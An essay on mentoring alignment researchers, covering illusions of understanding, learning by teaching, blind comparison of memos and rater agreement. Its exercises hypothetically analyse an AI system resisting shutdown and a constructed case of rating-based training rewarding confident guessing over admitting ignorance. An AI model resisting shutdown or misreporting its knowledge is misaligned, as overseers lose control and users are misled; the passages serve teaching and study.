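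Ratings measure only how well people think they understand. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested actual understanding by giving people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asking them to add the pedals, chain and rest of the frame. Of 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Many drew the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. 40% also made a mistake when they only had to choose the correct picture, so bad drawing wasn't the main problem. Telling another group beforehand to think about how a bicycle works didn't reduce the errors. Among 68 keen cyclists, 9% made a mistake in their drawing.

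Lawson's participants also rated their knowledge of bicycles before and after the task. The first group's average didn't change significantly, going from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 7, even though almost half of the group had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work properly. A mentor who relied on a drop in the ratings to spot gaps in understanding would have missed most of these people.

### Political policies

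Policies are closer to alignment claims than bicycles are, because people can't settle an argument about a policy by looking at it. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how policies work. Afterwards, people thought they understood the policies less well, and their opinions became more moderate. Neither change occurred when people listed reasons for their opinions instead. The result became popular because it seemed to offer a gentle way to reduce political extremism.

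The effect on opinions hasn't held up well. FORRT's replication page, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists two attempts to repeat the 2013 study, and both failed. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three repetitions with more than 1,000 people in total. People again said they understood less after explaining a policy, but their positions didn't become significantly more moderate. Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people held more extreme positions after setting out their understanding of a policy.

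Sloman and Vives (2022) did find a drop in both felt understanding and how extreme people's opinions were, but only for issues that people judge by their consequences. They found no drop for issues that involve protected values, which people refuse to trade against anything else. So a mentor can reasonably expect a mentee who writes out an argument to feel less sure of understanding it, but shouldn't expect the mentee to become less sure that its conclusion is true.

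Whether a mentor asks for mechanisms or reasons could still matter, even though part of the 2013 study failed to replicate. A mentee asked for reasons to believe that AI systems will seek power can list five without noticing that none of them explains how a system comes to seek it.

### From devices to abstract arguments

Wilson lists studies that found the illusion for economic and historical issues and mental disorders, as well as policies. All of these have causes and effects that someone can try to describe. The claim that a capable system will resist being switched off is also about causes and effects, so the finding probably extends to it. It is less clear whether the finding extends to claims such as "a thermostat isn't an agent", which aren't about a mechanism and which none of these experiments tested.

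Arguments also differ from devices in how people discover their mistakes. Someone who draws a bicycle with the chain around both wheels can check the drawing against a real bicycle. A mentee can learn something about shutdown by testing today's AI systems, but those tests can't settle what a far more capable system would do. Mentees judge whether their explanations are complete by their own standards, so a mentee with a low standard may be satisfied with a bad explanation. Wilson reports that in earlier experiments the size of the drop depended partly on how complete people thought their own explanations were.

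*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand their own explanations. It follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than a feeling. A mentor can apply this view by looking at what the mentee can do with an argument, such as saying what it implies about a new case. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends formal models and preregistration (committing to predictions before seeing the data) to expose false understanding. A mentee can similarly write down what an argument predicts about three cases before discussing any of them.

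### Explanations written by AI

Many mentees will get their first explanation of an argument from a language model. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visualizations of how an AI system makes decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their ratings of trust by about 0.26 points. People whose felt understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust. These ratings don't show how much people's real understanding improved, if at all.

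There is some evidence that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of its behaviour, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that chatbots' advice can have the same effect, because it is fluent, arranges reasons in a neat chain and uses examples close to the user's life. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes that even a scientifically accurate video can lead people to overestimate what they have learned, and suggests giving them tasks afterwards. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

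So AI-written explanations probably make people feel that they understand more, but nobody seems to have measured how much of this feeling is justified when the explanation is about an abstract argument. A mentor can check whether one mentee's feeling is justified by asking about a case the AI's explanation didn't mention. In the test below, the mentee should write without a language model, or the mentor will be testing the model's explanation.

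### Testing one alignment claim

A mentor can adapt Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to the claim "a capable system will resist being switched off". The exercise takes perhaps half an hour. The mentee first needs a scale of understanding from 1 to 7, which a bicycle can illustrate. Someone who can explain only that pedalling makes the bicycle move rates a 1. Someone who can explain that the pedals turn a chain, which turns the back wheel, rates a 4. A 7 also requires explaining why the chain doesn't go around the front wheel and what changing gear does. The mentee rates their understanding of the claim on this scale and separately writes down how likely they think it is to be true.

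Next, the mentee writes out the mechanism, from a system that has just finished training to something it does to prevent a shutdown. A first attempt might be that the system has a goal, can't reach it when it is off, and will therefore stop people from switching it off. This sounds complete but leaves out most of the steps. The system has to predict that somebody may switch it off and that this would make its goal less likely to be reached. It also needs some way to prevent the shutdown, and it has to choose its actions based on such predictions.

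Resisting shutdown also has to be worth the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the system off, and that it will otherwise certainly finish its task. If it disables the switch, there is a 20% chance that people will notice and shut it down some other way. It finishes the task 90% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so a capable system whose only goal is the task will leave the switch alone. A mentee who finds this step has learned that the claim holds only if resisting makes the system more likely to finish its task.

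The mentor then asks one probing question, having written down an answer beforehand. The question might be, "If the system cares only about its current task, and people only ever switch it off between tasks, will it resist?" According to the mechanism, it won't, because it has nothing to gain. A mentee who answers that it will resist because it wants to survive has added a survival instinct that wasn't in the explanation. Another mentee might reply that nobody could be sure the system cares only about its current task. This is a good objection to the mentor's assumption, but it doesn't answer the question, so the mentor should still ask for an answer.

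Finally, the mentee gives both ratings again. If the understanding rating falls a lot, say from 6 to 3, the mentee has probably noticed a gap, and the mentor should ask where it is. An answer like "I don't know why it would expect to get away with it" is something to work on. If the mentee can't point to any step, the drop may just be the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found. Having the mentee also rate a claim they don't explain doesn't help much, since those ratings fall too.

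An unchanged rating can mean that the mentee understood the argument all along, or that they didn't notice what was missing, like the people who drew impossible bicycles. Their answer to the probing question helps distinguish the two. A mentee who answers it badly and still gives themselves a 6 needs the most attention.

The rating may also rise. Lawson's keen cyclists went from 5.4 to 5.6 after a task that most of them did well. According to research that Meyers and colleagues cite, explaining something can teach people about it, often better than reading about it twice. The higher rating is probably deserved if the mentee's answer was good. If not, the mentee may have been impressed by their own prose, and the mentor can ask for the answer to a new case a week later.

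Mentees will learn how the test works after a few rounds. Some may start with a rating of 3 because they expect to lower it anyway, or because the mentor seems to like modesty. To track progress, a mentor should therefore compare the ratings with the quality of the answers instead of treating lower ratings as an improvement. Explaining the argument to another person is another test, though it has problems too.

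### Talking a beginner out of a good intuition

People can be right about something they can't explain. Someone who draws a bicycle with the chain around both wheels may still ride one well, and experienced nurses could recognise infections in premature babies before they could say how. A mentee may have a sound suspicion that an argument about shutdown is missing something, explain it badly when tested, and conclude that the suspicion was worthless.

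Mentees may also give the mentor's opinion too much weight just after the test. In earlier experiments that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had failed to explain something revised their opinions on economic issues more towards the views of economists than towards the same views from members of the public. This happened even when they had failed to explain how a helicopter flies, rather than an economic issue. Deferring to economists about trade is often sensible, but experienced alignment researchers disagree about basic questions and may be wrong about them. A mentee who has just failed to explain their own view may accept the mentor's for reasons unrelated to its quality.

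Before the test, the mentee can guard against this by writing down the intuition and the case that suggested it. The mentor can point out which step of the explanation is missing but leave their own view of the claim for a later meeting. Some of the drop in confidence can last a week, so the next meeting may be too soon. When they return to the claim, they can start by asking whether the argument handles the case the mentee wrote down.

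## Explaining an argument to a newcomer as a test

Someone who writes out an argument alone can skip a step without noticing. A listener who is new to the argument may get lost at that step and ask about it. Teachers have long believed that explaining a subject also helps the explainer. AFFINE, a recent alignment seminar, gave participants an app for offering to explain topics to each other. A mentor can use this kind of explaining as both practice and a test, though nearly all the research is about its value as practice.

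### Running the exercise

The exercise takes about half an hour, not counting preparation:

1. The mentee chooses one argument and writes its conclusion in a sentence. The mentor privately lists the steps that a complete explanation needs.
2. They find a listener who doesn't know the field's vocabulary and doesn't mind interrupting.
3. The mentee explains the argument aloud for five minutes, without notes.
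4. The listener asks questions for ten minutes, and the mentor writes them down word for word.
5. The listener restates the argument and applies it to a case the mentee didn't mention. The mentee doesn't correct anything until the listener has finished.

The last step is necessary because newcomers can also feel they understand when they don't, and polite ones will nod anyway. Newcomers may not know what to ask, so the mentor can give them prompts. Fiorella (2023), in *Learning by Teaching*, suggests asking for a concrete example or asking how an idea would apply in a particular situation. The mentee should be free to draw. In one experiment Fiorella describes, students who drew while explaining did better a week later than students who only explained or only drew.

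### Preparing, teaching and remembering

Most experiments on learning by teaching use a short science text and a test with known answers. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (Fiorella, 2013) reports four experiments with a lesson on the Doppler effect, which makes a siren's pitch drop as it passes. Some students studied the lesson expecting to teach it, and others studied it expecting a test. Some of the students who expected to teach then recorded a video lecture.

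In the two experiments that tested students straight afterwards, those who had prepared to teach outscored those who had prepared for a test by 0.59 and 0.55 standard deviations, and giving the lecture made no further difference. In the other two, which tested students a week later, the advantage of preparing to teach had disappeared, but students who had given the lecture outscored those who had only prepared by 0.79 and 0.90 standard deviations. Fiorella and his supervisor, Richard Mayer, published results with this pattern in 2013 and 2014.

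The effects are smaller when averaged across more studies. Keiichi Kobayashi's 2019 meta-analysis of 28 studies, *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, found that preparing to teach improved learning by 0.35 standard deviations compared with ordinary studying, and that preparing and then teaching improved it by 0.56.

People seem to learn more from teaching when they know in advance that they will teach. Kobayashi, in *Interactive Learning Effects of Preparing to Teach and Teaching* (2024), combined 39 studies and found a benefit of 0.48 when students knew this while studying, and none (−0.02) when they didn't. The studies may differ in other ways, but a mentor loses nothing by announcing the exercise before the mentee starts reading.

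Teaching might help simply because it makes people recall what they have read. *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a 2018 experiment in which Koh, Lee and Lim tested this with 124 students. The students studied a text on the Doppler effect for ten minutes, expecting to teach it. For the next five minutes, one group taught it to a camera without notes, another taught from a script, a third wrote down everything they could remember, and the last did multiplication. On a surprise test a week later, the students who had taught without notes and those who had written down what they remembered did about equally well, and both groups did better than the other two.

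This suggests that recall explains much of the benefit. But all the students had prepared to teach and none had an audience, so the experiment couldn't measure what either adds. Fiorella cites two later studies in which explaining from memory worked better than just recalling. Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is Learning by Teaching Other Students Effective?*, calls the evidence for the recall explanation "highly limited or mixed".

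On either view, the mentee should put the notes away. But the disagreement matters for deconfusion, because a mentee can remember a muddled argument better and still be confused. The exercise also has to make mentees notice and fix problems in the argument.

### Reciting and rebuilding

*Understanding Tutor Learning* (Roscoe and Chi, 2007) distinguishes two ways of explaining. In knowledge-telling, tutors recite what they have read. In knowledge-building, they check their own understanding as they talk, draw new inferences and repair mistakes. Tutors who did more knowledge-building generally learned more, but most tutors mainly recited. In one study of fifth- and sixth-graders tutoring classmates in mathematics, 69% of the tutors' actions were showing or telling the other child what to do, and 16% were encouraging the child to take part or building on what the child said.

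Training reduced the reciting but didn't stop it, and in another study many tutors went back to it when researchers took away their prompt cards. This may be why tutors benefit by only about 0.35 standard deviations on average. Roscoe and Chi found just six studies that measured both what tutors did and what they learned, so it is hard to be sure.

A mentee who recites an argument can sound fluent, especially if the argument comes with a famous example. The mentor can prevent this by asking for an explanation that uses none of the source's examples. Some reciting is fine, though, because a listener needs some basic facts before a discussion can start.

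### What the listener's questions add

In *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* (2014), Rod Roscoe considers whether tutors recite because they don't check their own understanding enough. If so, a listener's questions should help, and some evidence suggests they do. In *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring*, Roscoe and Chi (2004) had students study a text about the eye. Seven then taught it to another student, and ten recorded a lesson on video. Those who taught in person were better at defining terms afterwards. They also scored higher on harder questions, but this difference could have been due to chance.

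The seven listeners asked 240 questions about the material. Roscoe and Chi classed 88 as deep, meaning that the question contained or required an inference. The tutors went beyond the text in 41% of their responses to deep questions and 14% of their responses to shallow ones. They were also more likely to comment on their own understanding after a deep question (48%) than after a shallow one (21%).

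Tutors can still waste a good question. One tutor explained that the cornea does most of the bending of light in the eye, and that the lens does the rest by changing its thickness. The listener asked whether the cornea changes too and, when the tutor said no, asked how it could provide 70% of the focusing power. The tutor replied that he didn't know and that the answer wasn't in the text. But a surface can bend light without changing shape, as glasses do, and has to change only to adjust the focus between near and far things. The listener had found an ambiguity in "focusing" that the tutor could have resolved with a minute's thought. When a mentee answers a question with "I don't know", the mentor should have them return to it after the session.

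It is less clear that a live listener improves learning overall. In *Interactivity*, Kobayashi (2019) estimates a benefit of 0.84 standard deviations for people who prepared to teach face to face and then did so, compared with 0.48 for those who taught by video or in writing. But the 0.84 figure comes from only four groups. In the larger study from which Roscoe and Chi took their data, students who explained the text to themselves learned more than those who taught it, although the tutors hadn't known beforehand that they would teach. Fiorella mentions an experiment in which imagining teaching worked better than teaching a peer, and says that listeners rarely ask deep questions.

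A mentee who only wants to learn an argument might do just as well explaining it to an empty room. A listener matters more when the explanation is a test of understanding, because the listener can ask questions that haven't occurred to the mentee.

### A constructed example

This example and its numbers are invented. Maya, a mentee, wants to explain to Tom, a nurse, why training an AI system on people's ratings could make it dishonest.

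Maya says that a company asks people to rate the system's answers from 1 to 10, then trains the system to give more answers like the ones they rate highly. She concludes that this optimizes the system for approval rather than truth, so it will learn to deceive people.

Tom asks why people would approve of answers that aren't true. If he noticed that an answer was wrong, he would give it a 1. Wouldn't the system learn that the best way to get a good rating is to be right?

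Maya replies that raters make mistakes, but this doesn't complete her argument. If raters sometimes miss an error, wrong answers get higher ratings than they deserve, but correct answers still get higher ratings on average. Maya still needs to give a case in which a dishonest answer is rated above an honest one.

After some thought, she finds one. Suppose the system doesn't know the answer to a question. If it admits this, raters give it a 5. If it guesses confidently, it is right 30% of the time. Raters give a guess a 9, or a 1 if they notice that it's wrong. If they notice half of the wrong guesses, guessing scores 6.2 on average (0.65 × 9 + 0.35 × 1), so training favours guessing. If they notice 90% of them, guessing scores only about 4, and training favours admitting ignorance. The two strategies score the same when raters notice about 71% of the wrong guesses.

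In the repaired version, if raters miss too many wrong guesses, training on their ratings encourages a system to guess confidently when it doesn't know the answer. Tom restates this correctly. When the mentor asks him about medicine, he says he would worry less about answers on drug doses, which a rater can look up, than about predictions of how a patient will be doing in ten years.

The repaired claim is narrower than the original. Maya has dropped the word "deceive", because a system can guess confidently without intending to mislead anyone. She also has a question that an experimenter could answer, which is whether the trained system will guess more on topics that raters check less carefully.

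### Satisfied newcomers and baffled ones

An oversimplified explanation can pass this test because the newcomer doesn't know enough to object. Maya could have told Tom that the system wants high ratings, as a student wants good marks, and will therefore lie whenever it can get away with it. Tom might have been just as happy with this explanation, and he could have restated it perfectly. But rewarding a system for something doesn't settle what the system will want, as with the system that learned to reach red doors. Tom would also have thought the system would tamper with its ratings if it got the chance, which the argument about guessing gives no reason to expect.

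Someone who thinks clearly can also fail the test. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton at Stanford, some people tapped out the rhythm of a song and others tried to recognise it. According to *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers vastly overestimated how recognisable their songs were. They could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for this difficulty in imagining not knowing something you know. A mentee who says "training selects for approval" may have every step of the argument in mind and not realise that the listener has none of them.

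Anxiety can have a similar effect. Fiorella describes a study in which preparing to teach didn't help students learn probability, probably because they were anxious about teaching. Frequent, informal tests are therefore better than a formal exam.

Shimi's distinction between being confused and merely not having studied a subject is useful when a mentee's explanation fails. The argument may have a hole in it, or the mentee may have forgotten that the listener didn't know what "training" means.

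The list of questions helps the mentor tell these apart. After the listener has left, the mentee answers each question again for the mentor, in any vocabulary they like. If Maya had immediately given the case about guessing, that would have shown she understood the argument and had only left out a step. If she could only have repeated that raters make mistakes, the gap would have been in her understanding. Questions about what a word means usually reveal less, unless the mentee can't answer them for the mentor either.

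A second listener who knows the subject can catch false simplifications that the newcomer accepted. The mentee might switch to safer technical language for an expert, so the expert should hear the same explanation, including the comparisons to students and marks. The expert then has to name a false step and give a case in which it fails, because the mentee learns little about the explanation if the expert only disagrees with the conclusion.

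An expert can't replace the newcomer, because experts, like listeners who already know the song, may fill in a missing step without noticing that the mentee left it out. An expert who heard Maya's first explanation might have thought of unchecked questions at once and never asked why approval and truth wouldn't always match. A language model is likely to be a poor newcomer for the same reason, since its training data probably includes the argument many times.

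## Judging whether a mentee has become less confused

A mentee can explain one argument to a newcomer without gaps and still be confused about the next topic. After several months, a mentor will want to know whether the mentee's thinking has become clearer in general, and may have to convince a funder that it has.

### Checking what the mentee has produced

In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion*, Adam Shimi (2021) claims that deconfusion is easier to check than most formal fundamental research, because it makes vague intuitions concrete and always has an application. He asks whether a handle fits the original intuitions and helps with the application. People may disagree about the answers, but they are at least arguing about something fixed. Shimi judges a translation by the same standards as a handle, and a language by whether people can use it to build the handles they wanted it for.

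Suppose a mentee has spent a month on what it means for a language model to be honest, and proposes that a model is honest if it asserts only what it believes. The mentor can check this definition against a list of cases the mentee wrote before proposing it, since the mentee's intuitions may have shifted to suit the definition afterwards. To check whether the definition is useful, the mentor can ask which of two planned honesty tests a company should run. If the definition doesn't help answer that question, it fails for that purpose, even if it fits every case on the list.

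But the mentee may have taken a good definition from their reading or the mentor's hints, and a clear thinker may fail to find one because the concept is too hard. So the mentor also has to pay attention to how the mentee reasons.

### Six signs of progress

With the same example, a mentor could look for these signs:

- **The mentee gives an unclear case unprompted.** They ask whether a model is dishonest when it writes a liar's lines in a play.
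- **They keep one meaning for a word through an argument.** If "believes" means "would say if asked" in the first paragraph and "acts on" in the third, they haven't done this. The mentor can check by putting the definition in place of the word each time.
- **They say what would change their conclusion.** They would give up the definition if, say, nobody could find out what a model believes except by asking it.
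- **They drop a question for a stated reason.** They stop asking about fiction because neither of the company's tests uses it.
- **They predict where a definition will fail.** Before anyone attacks theirs, they say that it will give no answer for a model whose replies depend on how people phrase the question.
- **They separate "I don't know" from "the question is ill-formed".** Whether a model saw a certain article in training has an answer, even if the mentee doesn't know it. Whether the model believes the article while nobody is running it may have no answer until somebody makes "believes" more precise.

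Most of these signs are the opposites of Shimi's symptoms of confusion. For instance, people who have intuitions about only a small part of a concept rarely think of its unclear cases. People who can't say what would change their conclusion tend to have unproductive disagreements. Shimi compares them to two programmers who argue about a function but can't name an input for which they want different outputs. The support for dropping questions comes from Schoenfeld's mathematician, who quickly abandoned bad ideas.

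No study seems to have tested whether any of the six identifies alignment trainees who think more clearly. The absence of a symptom is also weak evidence of clearer thinking, since a mentee may avoid contradicting themselves only because they say almost nothing.

### How experts and novices see a problem

The evidence from physics is better. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates tended to put problems with the same objects together, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped them by the physical law that would solve the problem.

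The researchers then asked two experts and two novices to say everything they could about certain kinds of problem. One expert said that one can use conservation of energy if an inclined plane is smooth, but has to account for friction if it isn't. One novice listed many relevant features, such as the plane's angle and the block's mass, but often didn't say what to do with them. This gives some support to treating the ability to predict failures as a sign that a mentee is less confused, because someone who knows when a rule applies also knows where it will fail.

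Another expert usually thought of a physical law that might apply after reading about a fifth of a problem, then checked it against the rest. For example, when she read that a block was dropped from a height, she thought of conservation of energy, then looked for a definite final state and any loss of energy. A mentee who says what would change their conclusion does something similar.

In a further test, experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The experts' words were nearly always a subset of the novices' words. So a mentor can't learn much from which facts a mentee mentions, and should ask what the mentee infers from them.

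A fourth-year physics student sorted physics problems partly by law and partly by object. He put force problems with pulleys, springs and inclined planes in separate piles, and he often chose a different law from the one the researchers considered best. Psychologists call this kind of reorganisation of ideas conceptual change. If it is usually as gradual as this student's sorting suggests, a mentee's progress may first appear as a better kind of mistake. For example, someone who used to divide AI systems into chatbots and robots might begin to divide them by whether they plan but put several in the wrong group, and a mentor who only counted errors would miss the improvement.

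All this evidence comes from very few people, and the problems had known solutions. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave similar tasks to three whole classes and report findings that contrast with the 1981 results. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they describe sorting by principle as one of several indirect indicators of expertise. Schoenfeld's sorting task is better evidence that a course can change how people group problems.

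### Signs that mislead

Chi and colleagues included two problems that mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum. One novice put them in a pile labelled "Conservation of Energy". A mentor can test a mentee who has learned the word "deception" in a similar way, by describing a program that "lies" about free disk space because of a rounding error.

Formal notation can mislead too. In the problem about the dropped block, the block lands on a spring and compresses it. A novice wrote down equations for the force of gravity and the force of the spring, and set the two forces equal. This looks competent, but it gives the compression at which the block could rest on the spring. The falling block compresses the spring more than twice that far. The expert didn't need an equation to see that she should compare the energy at the top with the energy at the bottom.

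A mentee who agrees with the mentor may have understood the mentor's view or merely absorbed it, and will say the same things either way. To tell the difference, the mentor can ask for the best case against a definition the mentor likes, or raise a question on which the mentee can't know the mentor's opinion. The mentee's confidence is no better a sign than agreement. Kahneman was confident in his assessments of officer candidates even though they were worthless.

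Judges may favour long answers less than one would expect. In *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*, Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues had students explain a mathematical concept to someone who had never met it. Experts compared the answers in pairs and chose the one that showed better understanding. The researchers used the size of the scanned file as a rough measure of answer length. In three studies, its correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.28, 0.13 and 0.15, none of them statistically significant. The first figure comes from only 20 students, so length may still have had some influence, but a word limit is easy to set.

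### When a mentee sounds less sure

A mentee might say in the first month that an honest model would obviously be safer, and in the fourth month that it depends. This is progress if they have realised that a model could honestly announce a harmful plan and then carry it out. But they may instead have lost so many arguments that they no longer commit to anything, or be hedging because they have noticed that the mentor respects people who do.

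When a mentee answers "it depends", the mentor can ask what it depends on to find out whether they are less confused or have only lost confidence. A mentee who has made progress might reply that it depends on whether the danger comes from what the model hides or from what it does. Someone who has only lost confidence will probably be equally unsure about everything, including claims they used to have good reasons for. It also helps to ask for a case that would make the mentee more certain, because "it depends" isn't very useful if nothing could change it.

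Hesitation isn't a bad sign in itself. In their first sort, the physicists took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with about 30 for the undergraduates. Certainty isn't always a bad sign either, since someone who has learned Cantor's theory is right to be sure about whether 8 plus infinity is infinity.

### Comparing memos without knowing which came first

A mentor who has spent months with a mentee wants to see improvement, and knows which work is recent. Interviews don't solve this, since according to Bisson and colleagues they require skilled and consistent interviewers and still don't always give trustworthy results. A blind comparison of written work is a better test. It could go as follows:

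1. Choose two topics that the training won't cover, such as what it means for a system to "know" something and what makes two copies of a program "the same system".
2. Before the training, half of the mentees write a memo on the first topic and half on the second. After the training, they swap. (If everyone wrote on the same topic last, the later memos might be better only because that topic was easier.)
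3. Every memo has the same limits, say 90 minutes and 800 words. The mentees write without a language model, for a reader who doesn't know the field's vocabulary.
4. Somebody who won't be rating the memos removes names and dates and puts each mentee's two memos side by side in random order.
5. Two mentors, one of them from outside the programme, separately choose the clearer memo in each pair and copy out a sentence that influenced their choice.
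6. When they have finished, they go through the pairs again and guess which memo came later.

The outside mentor is needed because the mentor who did the training may recognise and reward favourite phrases. The last step helps detect a change of style. If the raters can tell which memos were written later but don't find them clearer, the mentees have probably learned to write like people in the programme.

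It makes sense to compare memos instead of marking each one because people seem to be better at comparing two things than at judging one against a set of criteria. Jones, Bisson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring conceptual understanding in randomised controlled trials*, add that many existing measures test only surface understanding, and that good ones are slow and expensive to develop. When Bisson and colleagues randomly split ten judges into two groups of five, the groups' scores for the same answers correlated at about 0.75 on average. With two groups of fifteen, the average correlation was 0.87. Giving some of the judges notes on what makes a good answer made little difference.

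It is less certain what the judges were measuring. Their scores correlated moderately with students' course results and with two established tests, but hardly at all (0.09) with a calculus test, which itself seemed unreliable. Bisson and colleagues also recommend at least ten judges. Few programmes could find that many, so using two mentors is a compromise.

### What the numbers would mean

Suppose there are 20 mentees, perhaps over several rounds of a programme, and one rater finds the later memo clearer in 15 of the 20 pairs. A rater who was guessing would do at least this well about 2% of the time, because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes of 20 coin tosses have 15 or more heads.

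This means that guessing is a poor explanation of the result, not that the training has a 98% chance of having worked. The 95% confidence interval for how often this rater would prefer the later memo runs from 51% to 91%, so the improvement could be tiny or very large. A disappointing result wouldn't show that the training was useless. Even if the later memo were clearer 65% of the time, a perfect judge would choose it in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about a quarter of the time.

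Now suppose the two raters choose the same memo in 14 of the 20 pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far this exceeds the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each rater chooses the left-hand memo ten times and the right-hand memo ten times, the two would agree on half the pairs by chance. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8.

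Kappa also depends on how one records the choices. If each rater preferred the later memo in 15 pairs, recording "earlier" or "later" instead of "left" or "right" gives a kappa of only 0.2 for the same 14 agreements. Chance agreement under the formula is now 62.5%, because both raters mostly chose "later". But if they did so because the later memos were better, their agreement wasn't due to chance, so it makes more sense to record "left" or "right".

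The same problem arises if raters mark whether a memo contains one of the six signs and nearly all the memos do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether points that human reviewers had made about scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of 568 points, but kappa was only 0.12, presumably because they judged most of the points correct. A mentor should therefore report the raw counts along with kappa.

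Even excellent figures wouldn't show that the training made the later memos clearer. The mentees had already practised by writing the first memo, and they might have improved without the programme. People on the waiting list could serve as a comparison group by writing both memos before they start. Agreement between the raters doesn't show that they are right, since they may both like the same bad style of argument. Testing whether the improvement lasts would require another memo six months after the mentor has stopped helping.

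A mentor with only one mentee can't learn much from one pair of memos, since someone guessing which is later would be right half the time. Five pairs on different topics would be more informative, because a guesser would get all five right only about 3% of the time. However, the mentee would have to write ten memos.

### How well experts agree about research

Experts often disagree about open-ended research, so the two mentors probably will too. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They report intraclass correlations, which estimate the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves. The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Earlier studies that they cite put the figure for a single reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37, so it would take 6 to 15 reviewers to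 reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. If the figure for a single reviewer were 0.26, the average of two reviewers' scores would have a reliability of only about 0.41.

Finding a less severe mentor wouldn't help much, because only 3.1% of the disagreement came from individual reviewers' stable tendencies. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

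Some of the low agreement figures may be misleading, because experts find it hard to agree on a ranking when everything they assess is about equally good. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies with low agreement had looked only at a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and that agreement was better over the full range. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assessed applications to a European scheme, usually three per proposal. But a programme that selects its mentees carefully may well have a similarly narrow range of mentees.

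Judging research ideas is closer to what the mentors have to do. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), experts rated the novelty of 98 ideas from 1 to 10. Two experts gave the same idea the same score 19.6% of the time, and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of ideas generated by language models, and agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time. They could also call a tie, so 56.8% is better agreement than it would be if they had only two options, as in a choice between two memos.

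In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five researchers predicted which of two ideas in their own field would work better. An individual's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time. Each person presumably counted towards their own majority, so this is only about six percentage points above the 69% expected from random guessing.

Experts agree much more on narrower questions. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators judged whether descriptions of research ideas were complete enough to turn into code, and what was missing if they weren't. They agreed about completeness for 92% of 163 real descriptions and 96% of 200 artificial ones, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.92. So the mentors might agree more if they also marked whether "know" changes its meaning in a memo, and where. But they could agree perfectly about a sign that has nothing to do with clear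 thinking, so they should still choose the clearer memo first.

Practice may also help. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed some of 75 public health professors a short training video before they scored descriptions of proposals. Those who watched it agreed more with each other, including the experienced reviewers. The two mentors could rate a few old memos, discuss their reasons, and then rate the real ones separately.

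The mentors shouldn't try to remove every disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that reviewers who always agree may be too alike to notice what the others miss. When the mentors choose different memos, they can compare the sentences they copied out. If one has found a contradiction that the other overlooked, they can reread the memo to settle the matter.

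## What training programmes tried and reported

Several programmes have tried to produce conceptual alignment researchers. They have published plans, participants' ratings and, in one case, an organiser's blunt assessment of his own programme. None seems to have had judges compare participants' earlier and later work without knowing which was which.

Adam Shimi ran Refine in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. MATS is a larger programme that places people with research mentors. AFFINE held its first seminar in the Czech countryside in 2026.

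| | Refine | MATS | AFFINE seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months | Twelve weeks | One month |
| Participants | Five | A new cohort each time | Thirty |
| Guidance | One generalist mentor | Experienced researchers | Each other, plus 19 mentors, some of them temporary |
| Main work | Inventing new research directions | Research with a mentor | Understanding topics and teaching them |
| New research expected | Yes | Yes | No |

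### Refine

Shimi wanted people who would come up with their own, radically different research agendas. Conjecture's plan was for participants to spend the first two weeks studying how research works, beginning with the history and philosophy of science and then turning to what makes it hard to gain knowledge about alignment. One topic was the "productive mistake", an approach that doesn't solve the problem but gives later researchers something to build on. Participants wrote their first blog posts after only a week of reading, discussion and exercises.

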